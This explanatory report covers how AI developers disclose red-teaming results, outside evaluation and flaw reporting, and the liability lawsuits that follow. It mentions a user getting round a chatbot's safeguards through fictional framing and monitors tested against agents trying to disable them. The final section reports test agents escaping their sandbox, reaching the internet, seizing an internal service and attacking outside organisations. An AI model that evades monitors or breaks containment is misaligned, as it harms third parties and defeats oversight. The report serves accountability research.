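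The reply no longer holds when a developer draws a broader conclusion from the same exercise. The developer needs a retest to claim that it fixed the failures it found, and a comparison to claim that its model is safer than others. Calling a model "extensively red-teamed" suggests, without giving a number, that failures are now rare, which a search for examples can't show. The two companies' published rates would be little help to the woman's lawyer in arguing that a rival's chatbot would have given a safer answer. The lawyer would have to ask both systems the same questions the same number of times and have pharmacists score the answers without knowing which system wrote them.

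## How much developers disclose and what outside testers can check

The woman's lawyer can put the same questions to a public chatbot as often as the budget allows, but the answers won't show what the developer found before release or who knew about it. Without a court order, the lawyer has to rely on what the company has published and what outside testers have been able to see. Several groups now measure how much companies publish.

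### A hundred indicators for 13 companies

The most detailed count of what developers disclose is the annual Foundation Model Transparency Index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which range from the data used to train a model to the rules for its users. A company earns a point for each indicator on which it has disclosed enough. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

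On the five indicators that deal with risk, the companies earned 32 per cent of the available points. Nine companies listed the risks they had considered, but only four published the results of risk tests when they released the model. Eight listed the safeguards they had added after the main training, and only three published evidence of how well those safeguards worked.

The scores allow an item-by-item comparison of five developers' main models as of May 2025:

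| Disclosed? | IBM (Granite 3.3) | Anthropic (Claude 4) | OpenAI (o3) | Google (Gemini 2.5) | xAI (Grok 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks considered | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Results of risk tests, at release | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outside parties hired to evaluate risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Which safeguard addresses which risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
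| Evidence that the safeguards work | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The table describes mid-2025, and these companies have all released newer models since. A "yes" can also describe very different testing, because none of the risk indicators covers how many hours the testers spent, how many attempts they made or how a judge decided what counted as a failure. Anthropic and OpenAI have identical columns, but their red teams may not have done comparable work.

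IBM's column shows that a company can publish far more than its rivals and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that the others could publish everything. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, which is small for this industry, and developers of less capable models have fewer dangerous findings to protect. But naming outside evaluators endangers nobody, however capable the model is, and Google and xAI had not named theirs.

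Companies publish far more about what their models can do than about what could go wrong. Wan, Klyman and colleagues attribute this to commercial incentives, because good capability results help sell a model while risk results could help someone sue. Developers rarely give this reason themselves.

The index is best known for the fall in its average score, from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Much of that fall may come from changes to the index. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. All 14 companies prepared their own reports in 2024, but only seven did in 2025, and the researchers searched public documents for information on the other six, including Anthropic. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian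 news report on the index, also advised caution in interpreting the fall.

Some of the decline was real, since a few companies stopped publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer disclosed how much computing power it had used in training. This is not evidence that companies disclose less about red teaming than they used to.

### Late and missing cards

Google's poor marks are consistent with how it released Gemini 2.5 Pro the same year. It made the model available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a card in August. When a card is late, people who start using the model on the first day can't consult it, and unless the card gives dates for the tests, readers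 can't tell whether the developer finished them before release.

Kumari, writing in November 2026, describes current practice at two of these companies. Google runs automated safety tests alongside manual red teaming by specialist teams, and its Gemini documentation reports content safety separately from advanced capabilities. OpenAI combines automated tests with expert reviews under its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In October it also described testing its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable them. This is more than either company offered with its late or missing card in 2025, but it only describes methods. To judge a particular release, an outsider would need the hours spent testing, the scoring rule and the fixes.

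xAI has done less to recover. In July 2026 it received an overall F in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies twice a year, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. For this index, seven experts volunteer to grade the companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that the companies can choose to complete. Two of its six categories matter most for red teaming:

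| | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D |
| Z.ai | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | D- |

OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment, which the institute attributes to a broader set of tests and more varied work with outside testers.

These grades are expert opinions, and another panel might mark differently. The institute also openly wants to put pressure on companies' reputations. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs. The scores also combine how well a company tests with how much it discloses, because the experts can only grade the testing they know about, so a company that tested thoroughly and told nobody could get an F.

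Google earned one of the five risk points in the transparency index, but a year later it got the same grade for risk assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI in the safety index. The scores alone don't show whether Google improved or the experts gave credit for work that the transparency researchers didn't count.

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that companies should report in standard categories and on a fixed schedule, as they do in financial reports. They also want companies to state who in management and on the board is ultimately responsible for risk. Outsiders could then at least find out who should have known about a danger before release. Both have a stake in the idea, since Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that has drafted its own disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it.

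Partnership on AI also studied what 13 providers publish after releasing their models, including reports of incidents and policy violations, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Such reports would let outsiders compare the failures testers found with those users encountered.

### Agents built on somebody else's model

Developers disclose less about agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools and little supervision. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues looked up 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. They relied on public information and emails with developers, and did not test the agents. Each agent had eight safety entries, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 in total.

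According to the AI Agent Index website, developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. Developers had disclosed safety tests of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents that worked with the highest levels of autonomy. All four came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Nearly all 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Staufer and colleagues recorded only facts about the agent, so an agent with a blank entry may run on a model that has a long system card. The count therefore makes disclosure look somewhat worse than it is. But Staufer says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers "tick the AI safety box by focusing on the large language model underneath". His complaint is fair, because an agent can do things that a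 chatbot can't. If a pharmacy chain built an ordering agent on the chatbot from the painkiller case, the pharmacists' 400 questions wouldn't test whether the agent might send a customer the wrong drug.

The arrangement also makes blame harder to assign. The company that sells the agent can blame the model's developer, which can reply that it never tested that agent. Unless one of them has published a test of the combination, an outsider may not know which company to ask.

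### What each kind of access allows

Outsiders can fill some of these gaps by running tests themselves. At a Stanford workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, described the usual alternative: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*).

An outside tester's independence depends partly on its contract with the developer. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, call a company's own staff first-party evaluators, its contractors second-party, and researchers who have no contract with it third-party. Companies use "third-party" more loosely. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) applies the term to assessors whom the developer brings in to confirm or add to the work of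 its internal teams, who carry out the main risk assessment.

Contractors usually see more than unaffiliated researchers do, but developers still tend to limit their access to the model, their technical information and their time. The painkiller case shows what a tester could learn from each kind of access:

| Access | What a tester could learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public chatbot | Whether today's version gives dangerous answers | How the version the woman used would have answered |
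| The pre-release model, with and without its filters | Whether the model gets the drugs wrong, and whether a filter catches the mistake | Whether staff already knew |
| The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | Possibly why brand names confuse it | Whether staff already knew |
| Test logs and internal reports | What the pharmacists found, who read it and what changed | Whether the tests were any good, unless the tester can also run the model |

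Campaigners for better access often focus on the model. The Future of Life Institute (2026), commenting on draft EU rules, welcomed a plan to give regulators access to a model's weights and the computers that host it, along with every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It argued that testing through an API, which lets other software send prompts to a model, misses some serious risks. This is persuasive for dangers such as a hidden objective. But somebody also has to read the company's documents to find out who approved a release and what they had read, because even complete access to the weights won't show that.

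Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Its founders propose a scale of "assurance levels", from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that would stay reliable even if somebody tried to deceive the auditor. This is still largely a plan, and one difficulty Fortune raises is finding enough qualified auditors.

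Limited time also restricts what outside testers can find, though less obviously than limited access. Long runs can reveal abilities that short ones miss, as in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests. Testers who have a model for only a few days may therefore underestimate what it can do, even with every safeguard switched off. Readers of a system card that says "tested by independent experts" need to know how long those experts had the model.

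The public seldom learns who gets special access. In the 2025 transparency index, only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they gave any outsiders special access and roughly how many people had it. Five companies disclosed that they gave outside researchers free credits, which cover use of the model but don't provide deeper access to it.

### Paying for the tests

Testers also need funding, and the interviews in China showed the risk of taking it from the company under test. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for companies to give external evaluators free access to the riskiest models, according to Fortune. This saves evaluators the cost of using the models, but they still have to pay salaries.

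Charitable donors have covered part of the cost of independent assessments so far. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls that funding unpredictable and too small, and proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund. An evaluator paid from a common fund would have less reason to please any one developer. However, the plan would have the Frontier Model Forum start the fund, and the Forum's members are the companies that evaluators would test. An evaluator that embarrassed several of them might still worry about its next grant, unless someone outside the industry decided who got the money.

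### Researchers who were never invited

People with no contract with a developer also find flaws, but many don't report them. Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors explained why in 2025. Researchers often don't know what to report or to whom, and they may fear legal trouble because a company's terms of use can forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection. Some tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several.

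The 34 authors propose a standard flaw report, modelled on those used in software security. It identifies the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies it violates. If the flaw is a harmful answer, the report should also give statistics on how often relevant prompts produce it. A researcher who reported the painkiller problem this way would write that the model gave a dangerous answer to, say, 9 of 50 questions with brand names. The developer could then run the same questions to check.

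They also ask developers for a research safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke the company's rules for testing. They want developers, many of which offer only an email address, to set up a proper reporting channel that lets researchers stay anonymous and still follow what happens to their reports. They also want companies that pay rewards for finding flaws to cover safety problems as well as security ones.

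The last part of the proposal is a coordination centre that would receive the reports and pass each one to every company affected. The centre would have to time its warnings carefully, since each company it told about an unfixed flaw could leak the details.

Companies have adopted some of this, but unevenly. The transparency index has seven indicators for how companies monitor a model after release, including safe harbours, rewards and a process for reporting flaws. In 2025, OpenAI earned five of the seven points, Anthropic four and Google three, while xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Midjourney earned none. OpenAI described its reward scheme in detail, but Anthropic left out key terms of its scheme. The researchers collected these scores within months of the proposal, so the scores show where companies started rather than how they responded to it.

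Legal protection still appears incomplete. In their public letter of September 2026, evaluators asked developers for protection from retaliation. Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reserves the right in its August 2026 *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to give no advance warning to a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. If a flaw may affect other companies' systems, Transluce may contact those companies itself, a task the 34 authors wanted a central body to do.

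### AEF-1 and the freedom to publish

Evaluators have also begun to set rules for themselves. At its launch, the AI Evaluator Forum announced AEF-1, a standard titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Speakers at the launch came from Transluce, METR, AVERI, the RAND Corporation and SecureBio, among others. Under requirement 5.4 of the standard, evaluators must publish and follow a policy on how they disclose the vulnerabilities they discover.

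Transluce wrote its policy to be consistent with that requirement, so the policy shows what 5.4 can mean in practice. It divides flaws into two groups. One is security vulnerabilities, which are reproducible weaknesses that nearly everyone agrees are bad, that attackers could soon use to do real harm, and that engineers know how to fix. For these, Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait and the developer is making an honest effort to fix the problem.

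Most failures of AI models belong to the other group, which Transluce calls behavioural flaws. These include flattery, manipulation, hate speech and harm to users' mental health. For these flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether the public is safer not knowing in the meantime.

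Under Transluce's policy, the lack of a complete fix is a reason not to delay publishing a weakness, which is a useful answer to developers who want to wait. The chatbot's mistake about the painkiller would probably be a behavioural flaw, because no attacker is involved and patients who knew about it could ask a pharmacist instead. Transluce could publish it straight away.

Transluce may still withhold details that would help someone make a weapon, and it may keep back some of its attack prompts so that it can check later whether a fix has worked. The Canadian AI Safety Institute takes a similar position. The UK AI Security Institute summarises that position as publishing an evaluation's purpose and method clearly, with "selective disclosure" of hazardous material.

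A bigger exception arises when Transluce accepts special access under a binding non-disclosure agreement, which may prevent it from following its own policy. In that case, it promises only to keep to the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows. Testers with the most access are often the most restricted in what they can disclose, and even an evaluator with a sound disclosure policy can be unable to publish its most important finding. This is a practical concern because OpenAI requires testers to get its approval before publishing.

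### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would match the commitment. Embedded evaluators could learn things that visiting testers rarely do, such as what engineers changed after a bad result, whether anyone repeated the test and which managers read the report. In the painkiller case, an embedded evaluator might have known about the four remaining dangerous answers in time to object before the release.

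The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on terms, which led to the dispute over publication that Reuters reported in October. In November Kumari wrote that much of the testing still took place within the companies. After two months the pledges had not yet changed this, though it was too early to call them a failure.

Developers' record on past promises is a reason for some caution. The Future of Life Institute reported in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models approached certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. The promise to embed evaluators is also voluntary, and a company could technically keep it by giving evaluators full access but letting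 them publish very little. The woman's lawyer would then know only that an independent evaluator had been given access.

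## What courts and regulators can establish without a public testing record

If the woman in the painkiller case sues, a court can order the developer to hand over its records, so she no longer depends on what it chooses to publish. Critics say responsibility for a harm is hard to assign without agreed testing standards. Whether that holds in court depends on what she has to prove. Her most likely claim is negligence, meaning that the developer carelessly injured her. Under US law, she must show that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered damage. She has to convince the jury that each is more likely than not.

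### Duty and damage

A company that offers a product to the public usually owes its users reasonable care, whether or not its industry has standards. Establishing that duty doesn't depend much on testing. The duty has limits, however. California's Supreme Court has held that drugmakers have no duty to bring allegedly safer alternatives to market more quickly, according to Law360's *How Calif. Ruling Defines Drug Cos.' R&D Responsibilities*. An AI developer might cite that ruling against a plaintiff who complains that the company held back a safer model. The ruling would help less against a plaintiff who says the released model was badly tested, and the article cautions that it doesn't excuse every early decision about a drug.

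Internal bleeding clearly counts as damage, but psychological harm may not. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, cites a case about gambling addiction in a federal court in New York. The court dismissed the claims because the state's product liability law required a physical injury, so a testing record would not have changed the result.

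### Breach, and the habits of an industry

A jury decides whether the developer breached its duty by asking what a reasonably careful developer would have done. Lawyers often answer with evidence of industry custom. If most developers tested medical questions with brand names and this one didn't, that suggests carelessness. If none did, the developer can argue that it was as careful as its rivals.

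Red teams differ so much in their time, testers and methods that either side in a lawsuit would struggle to prove an industry custom. Each would hire experts to describe good practice, and the experts would probably disagree. The lack of a standard therefore makes a case more expensive and its outcome harder to predict.

A negligence case is still possible without an industry testing standard, because custom is only evidence and a court may reject it. The classic American authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway. He wrote that a whole calling "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". If courts had to follow custom, the companies in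 an industry could lower their legal duty by all being careless.

Hand later proposed a rough test for deciding which precautions a careful person takes. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he wrote that a failure to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose that 50,000 people a year ask the chatbot about taking a brand-name painkiller with a blood thinner. One in five gets a dangerous answer, one in 500 of those ends up in hospital, and each of these patients loses $40,000. The expected loss is 50,000 × 1/5 × 1/500 × $40,000, or $800,000 a year. By this test, a developer that could prevent nearly all of it with a $200,000 filter should have done so.

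The numbers are invented and juries rarely do this calculation, but the example shows what a testing record contributes. Hospital data could supply the last two figures, and the developer's usage logs the number of questions, but only tests of the version she used can show how often it got the answer wrong.

A statute can also supply the standard. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, a plaintiff can use the defendant's breach of a safety law as proof of carelessness. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that four of eight early suits against OpenAI include such claims. When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked to have the suits heard together, they cited California's criminal laws on assisting suicide and involuntary manslaughter, but no law on how to test an AI system.

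### What the developer could foresee

A developer is negligent only if it could reasonably have foreseen this kind of harm. The legal standard is what a careful developer would have known, so a company can't avoid liability by never looking for problems. Proof of actual knowledge is still far stronger, and the painkiller record provides it because it identifies two managers who knew about the dangerous answers before release.

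The names of the people who reviewed the test results may also affect how much the developer pays. In California, a jury can award punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, against a company for what its employees did. The plaintiff has to show that an officer, director or managing agent took part in the conduct or approved it. If the developer recorded only that "the team reviewed the results", the plaintiff's lawyer would have to find out who reviewed them.

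### Whether a fix would have helped

Even if the developer was careless, it is liable only if the woman shows that a feasible precaution would probably have prevented her injury, meaning a probability above 50 per cent. The retest is useful evidence because extra refusal training reduced dangerous answers from 31 to 4, a fall of 87 per cent. If another round had worked equally well on the remaining questions, it would very likely have prevented the answer she received.

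The developer would reply, perhaps correctly, that the remaining four questions were the difficult ones, because they had survived the first round. Her lawyer would have a better argument if the record showed that engineers had tried a filter on brand names, that it worked, and that managers left it out. She would still need other evidence that she relied on the chatbot's answer.

Evidence of causation also has to match the particular injury. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. The two estates sued OpenAI separately, and OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the son's case as a duplicate. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April. He reasoned that whether the model encouraged delusions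 that led to violence against someone else is not necessarily the same issue as whether it encouraged self-harm. By the same reasoning, a red team that tested only for self-harm would produce evidence for the son's estate but little for his mother's.

### *Garcia* and the first ruling

Megan Garcia brought the first prominent American case of this kind in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. She sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The company's app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. Garcia alleged that the app's design was defective, partly because it lacked age checks and a way to report problems.

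The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, and in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of it continue. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, says the founders remained in the case because of their personal involvement with the product. The judge also found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google knew of the dangers. A motion to dismiss tests only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, so Garcia had not yet had to prove what any defendant knew.

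Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling settled. In strict product liability, a plaintiff has to prove a defect but not carelessness. The defendants argued that these rules don't apply to a chatbot because it is a service. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* reports that the court rejected this argument because the claims concerned the app's features, not the ideas it expressed. Mondaq describes the question as still open. Both descriptions are defensible, since the judge allowed the claims to proceed on that basis but made no final finding about the app.

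The parties settled before the court reached the merits, so nobody has ruled on whether Character Technologies tested its app carefully or whether better tests would have protected Garcia's son.

### *Raine* and the cases that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege in their complaint that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into a week to launch ahead of Google, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death, and no court has ruled on these claims.

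The complaint also uses data from after the release. According to Orlins, in *Objection*, it alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, while the conversations continued. If that is true, the company had a warning about this user, which is stronger evidence of foreseeability than a general test would be. The allegation doesn't show whether any staff saw the flags.

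OpenAI answered that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death, and listed "unforeseeable use" among its defences (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). It also argued that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times and that he got round its safeguards by claiming to be developing a fictional character. A testing record could be decisive on whether this use was foreseeable. Fictional framing is a familiar way to get round a chatbot's safeguards, and if OpenAI's testers had tried it on questions about suicide, the company could hardly call it unforeseeable. The record would help OpenAI, though, if it showed that the company had fixed the weakness its testers found.

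In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought together twelve suits, including *Raine*, so that a single judge could manage them. OpenAI supported combining the suits, and the Raines opposed it. The lawyers who proposed it alleged that OpenAI had designed and distributed ChatGPT "without reasonable safety testing and guardrails". The jury would have to decide how much testing was reasonable.

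The group of lawsuits has since grown. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October, two of them for people who say that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), a short local report. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, confirms that the litigation was continuing.

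OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. If it wins that argument, the families will rely more heavily on negligence, and evidence about how carefully OpenAI tested will matter more. If it loses, the Raines can argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, a theory described in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). California has a second test for defective designs. Once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks, which would be difficult for a developer with poor records.

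### Suing over the promise of safety

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own states' courts on 14 October 2026, and Florida had already sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states' main allegation in the October suits is that OpenAI deceived the public by saying its products were safe when they weren't. The states also allege that it rushed from one model to the next with too little safety testing, and they cite dangerous medical advice as one example of harm. Iowa added a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents.

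A deception claim avoids some of the difficulty with standards, because the state has to prove only that the company's statements misled people, not how much testing a careful developer would do. In the painkiller case, the state could base a claim on the phrase "extensively red-teamed", and the four dangerous answers in the retest would be evidence that it misled. The phrase's vagueness gives the developer some protection, because a court may dismiss it as a loose boast that no reasonable customer would rely on.

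The closest precedent for the families' claims is a social media case. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's verdict that Meta and YouTube were liable for harm to a child. The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed her regardless of the content she saw. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* warns that appeals courts have not yet settled the difficult questions, and Meta expects to win its appeal. Still, the jury assigned responsibility for product design in an industry with no agreed safety tests for such features, which counts against the strongest version of the critics' claim.

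### What courts have obtained so far

Defenders of private records can reply that courts can still obtain them. Before a trial, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath through a process called discovery. In one copyright dispute, for example, news organisations suing OpenAI asked for 120 million ChatGPT logs, and OpenAI offered 20 million. OpenAI then tried to search that sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, reports that a magistrate judge rejected this and that a district judge upheld her decision in January 2026. OpenAI had to produce all 20 million logs, with identifying details removed.

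A court that can order OpenAI to hand over logs of users' conversations could surely order a developer to produce a few hundred pages of test results. But the logs went to the plaintiffs under a protective order, which limits who may see them and how they may be used. The logs also don't show what OpenAI tested before release or who read the results.

In the chatbot cases, discovery has so far revealed little to the public about testing. The best-known claims come from the plaintiffs' complaints, not from court findings. OpenAI has submitted fuller logs of Adam Raine's conversations in its defence, but they remain under seal. Privacy is a good reason to seal the logs, which contain a dead teenager's account of his mental health, but it wouldn't justify sealing a summary of red-team results.

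Discovery is also slow. The February order in San Francisco stopped all motions over disputed discovery until the coordinated cases had a trial judge, although the parties still had to negotiate over outstanding requests. In August, a year after the Raines sued, the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' choice of lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Coordination should eventually save time, because every plaintiff can use the same set of documents.

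The cost of discovery excludes many people altogether. The San Francisco plaintiffs expected terabytes of data and numerous expert witnesses. A lawyer might accept that expense for 33 cases that include several deaths, but probably not for one person who spent two nights in hospital. A settlement can also end a case before anyone outside it sees the evidence. Discovery is therefore an answer to the critics in large cases that last long enough, but it gives most other injured people very little.

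### The incentive to write less down

A report that a chatbot gave 31 dangerous answers may help engineers make it safer, but if someone is later hurt, the report can become the best evidence against the developer. Its lawyers know this, so they might suggest running the tests through their own office or putting less in writing.

US law makes the first option look attractive. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects documents people prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so the pharmacists would still have to testify about the answers they saw. But the memo that linked those answers to the release decision might never reach the jury.

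Courts don't always let a company withhold a report because its lawyers commissioned it. After a data breach in 2019, lawyers for Capital One, an American bank, hired a security company to investigate. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons anyway. Red teaming before a release is even more clearly ordinary business, so a developer that sends every test result through a lawyer may get less protection than it hopes.

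Evidence from computer security suggests that companies try to keep findings about their failures from plaintiffs. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who deal with data breaches. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to write reports or recommend improvements, in case a plaintiff obtained the documents. This made it harder for the breached companies to learn from the breach.

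A case against Meta is a closer parallel. In October 2025 a judge in the District of Columbia found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings about harm to teenagers in order to reduce the company's liability. She refused to let Meta withhold the communications as privileged. Meta called them routine legal discussions and said it had deleted no research.

There is much less direct evidence about AI red teams. Developers publish little about failed fixes. They may fear lawsuits, but neglect or a wish to protect trade secrets could also explain this. The risk of lawsuits does give companies a reason to keep weaker records, and other technology companies appear to have acted on it, but it is unproven that AI developers keep weaker testing records for this reason.

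Companies also have reasons to keep records of their tests. Records can clear a company, and a jury may take the absence of tests as a sign of carelessness. A company has no general duty to create records, but it can be penalized for destroying relevant ones once it expects a lawsuit. In most American courts, a plaintiff can't use a fix made after an accident as proof of negligence, so companies needn't leave a danger in place for fear of appearing guilty. That rule doesn't cover what testers found before the accident. The temptation to avoid keeping records is greatest for a developer that finds a danger and releases the model anyway, since one that removes the danger has little to fear from its own record.

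### Europe's rule for withheld evidence

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant under the directive has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health.

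The claimant first presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and can take steps to protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

In the painkiller case, a saved copy of the conversation and the hospital's notes would probably be enough to make the claim plausible. The developer could then either hand over the pharmacists' findings or withhold them and defend a chatbot the court presumed to be defective. It could still ask the court to keep the 400 questions confidential.

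The presumption works less well against a company that has no testing records, because a court can make a manufacturer compile and organise the information it has but can't make it disclose a test that nobody ran or recorded. Another rule may help the claimant. The court must presume a defect or causal link if she shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove.

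A testing record also affects one of the manufacturer's defences. In many member states, a manufacturer is not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer whose own pharmacists found 31 dangerous answers could not use that defence.

Chatbots raise a further problem, because the directive doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled, under the older directive, that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer might compare its chatbot's answer to that newspaper's advice. The woman could reply that a newspaper only carries advice, whereas the chatbot is software that produces it, and that the software's faulty operation hurt her. Courts have not had time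 to decide between these arguments under the new rules.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can demand

A regulator can investigate before an injured person sues. In September 2026 an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which resembles a subpoena and can require documents, written answers and testimony. It can also order companies to file special reports about their business, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law.

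The agency has already used the second power to ask about testing. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies with companion chatbots, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they measured, tested for and monitored harm before and after release. It could ask similar questions about medical advice, such as which drugs the testers covered, who read the results, and what changed before launch. Because it can ask every company the same questions, it can also learn the industry's custom, which the woman's lawyer would struggle to do in a single case.

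The FTC enforces a law against unfair and deceptive practices, so it could challenge the claim "extensively red-teamed" if the company's files contradicted it. But the law restricts what the agency can publish, especially trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The agency may learn who approved the chatbot and what they had read, but the woman won't learn any of this unless the agency brings a case or releases a report.

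## Who answers when the testing itself does damage

The lawsuits over chatbots concern products that people were already using. In the summer of 2026, AI models also did harm during tests of how dangerous they were. Several developers and one government tester disclosed that models had attacked real organisations or people who had no part in the testing. Nobody disputes that this was harmful, so the incidents are a good way to check whether outsiders can assign responsibility without agreed standards.

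### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident began inside OpenAI, which was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well a model can exploit software weaknesses, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It intended to keep the agents off the internet and, in most tests, apart from one another.

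OpenAI's technical report describes several early warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down and made repairs. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet again.

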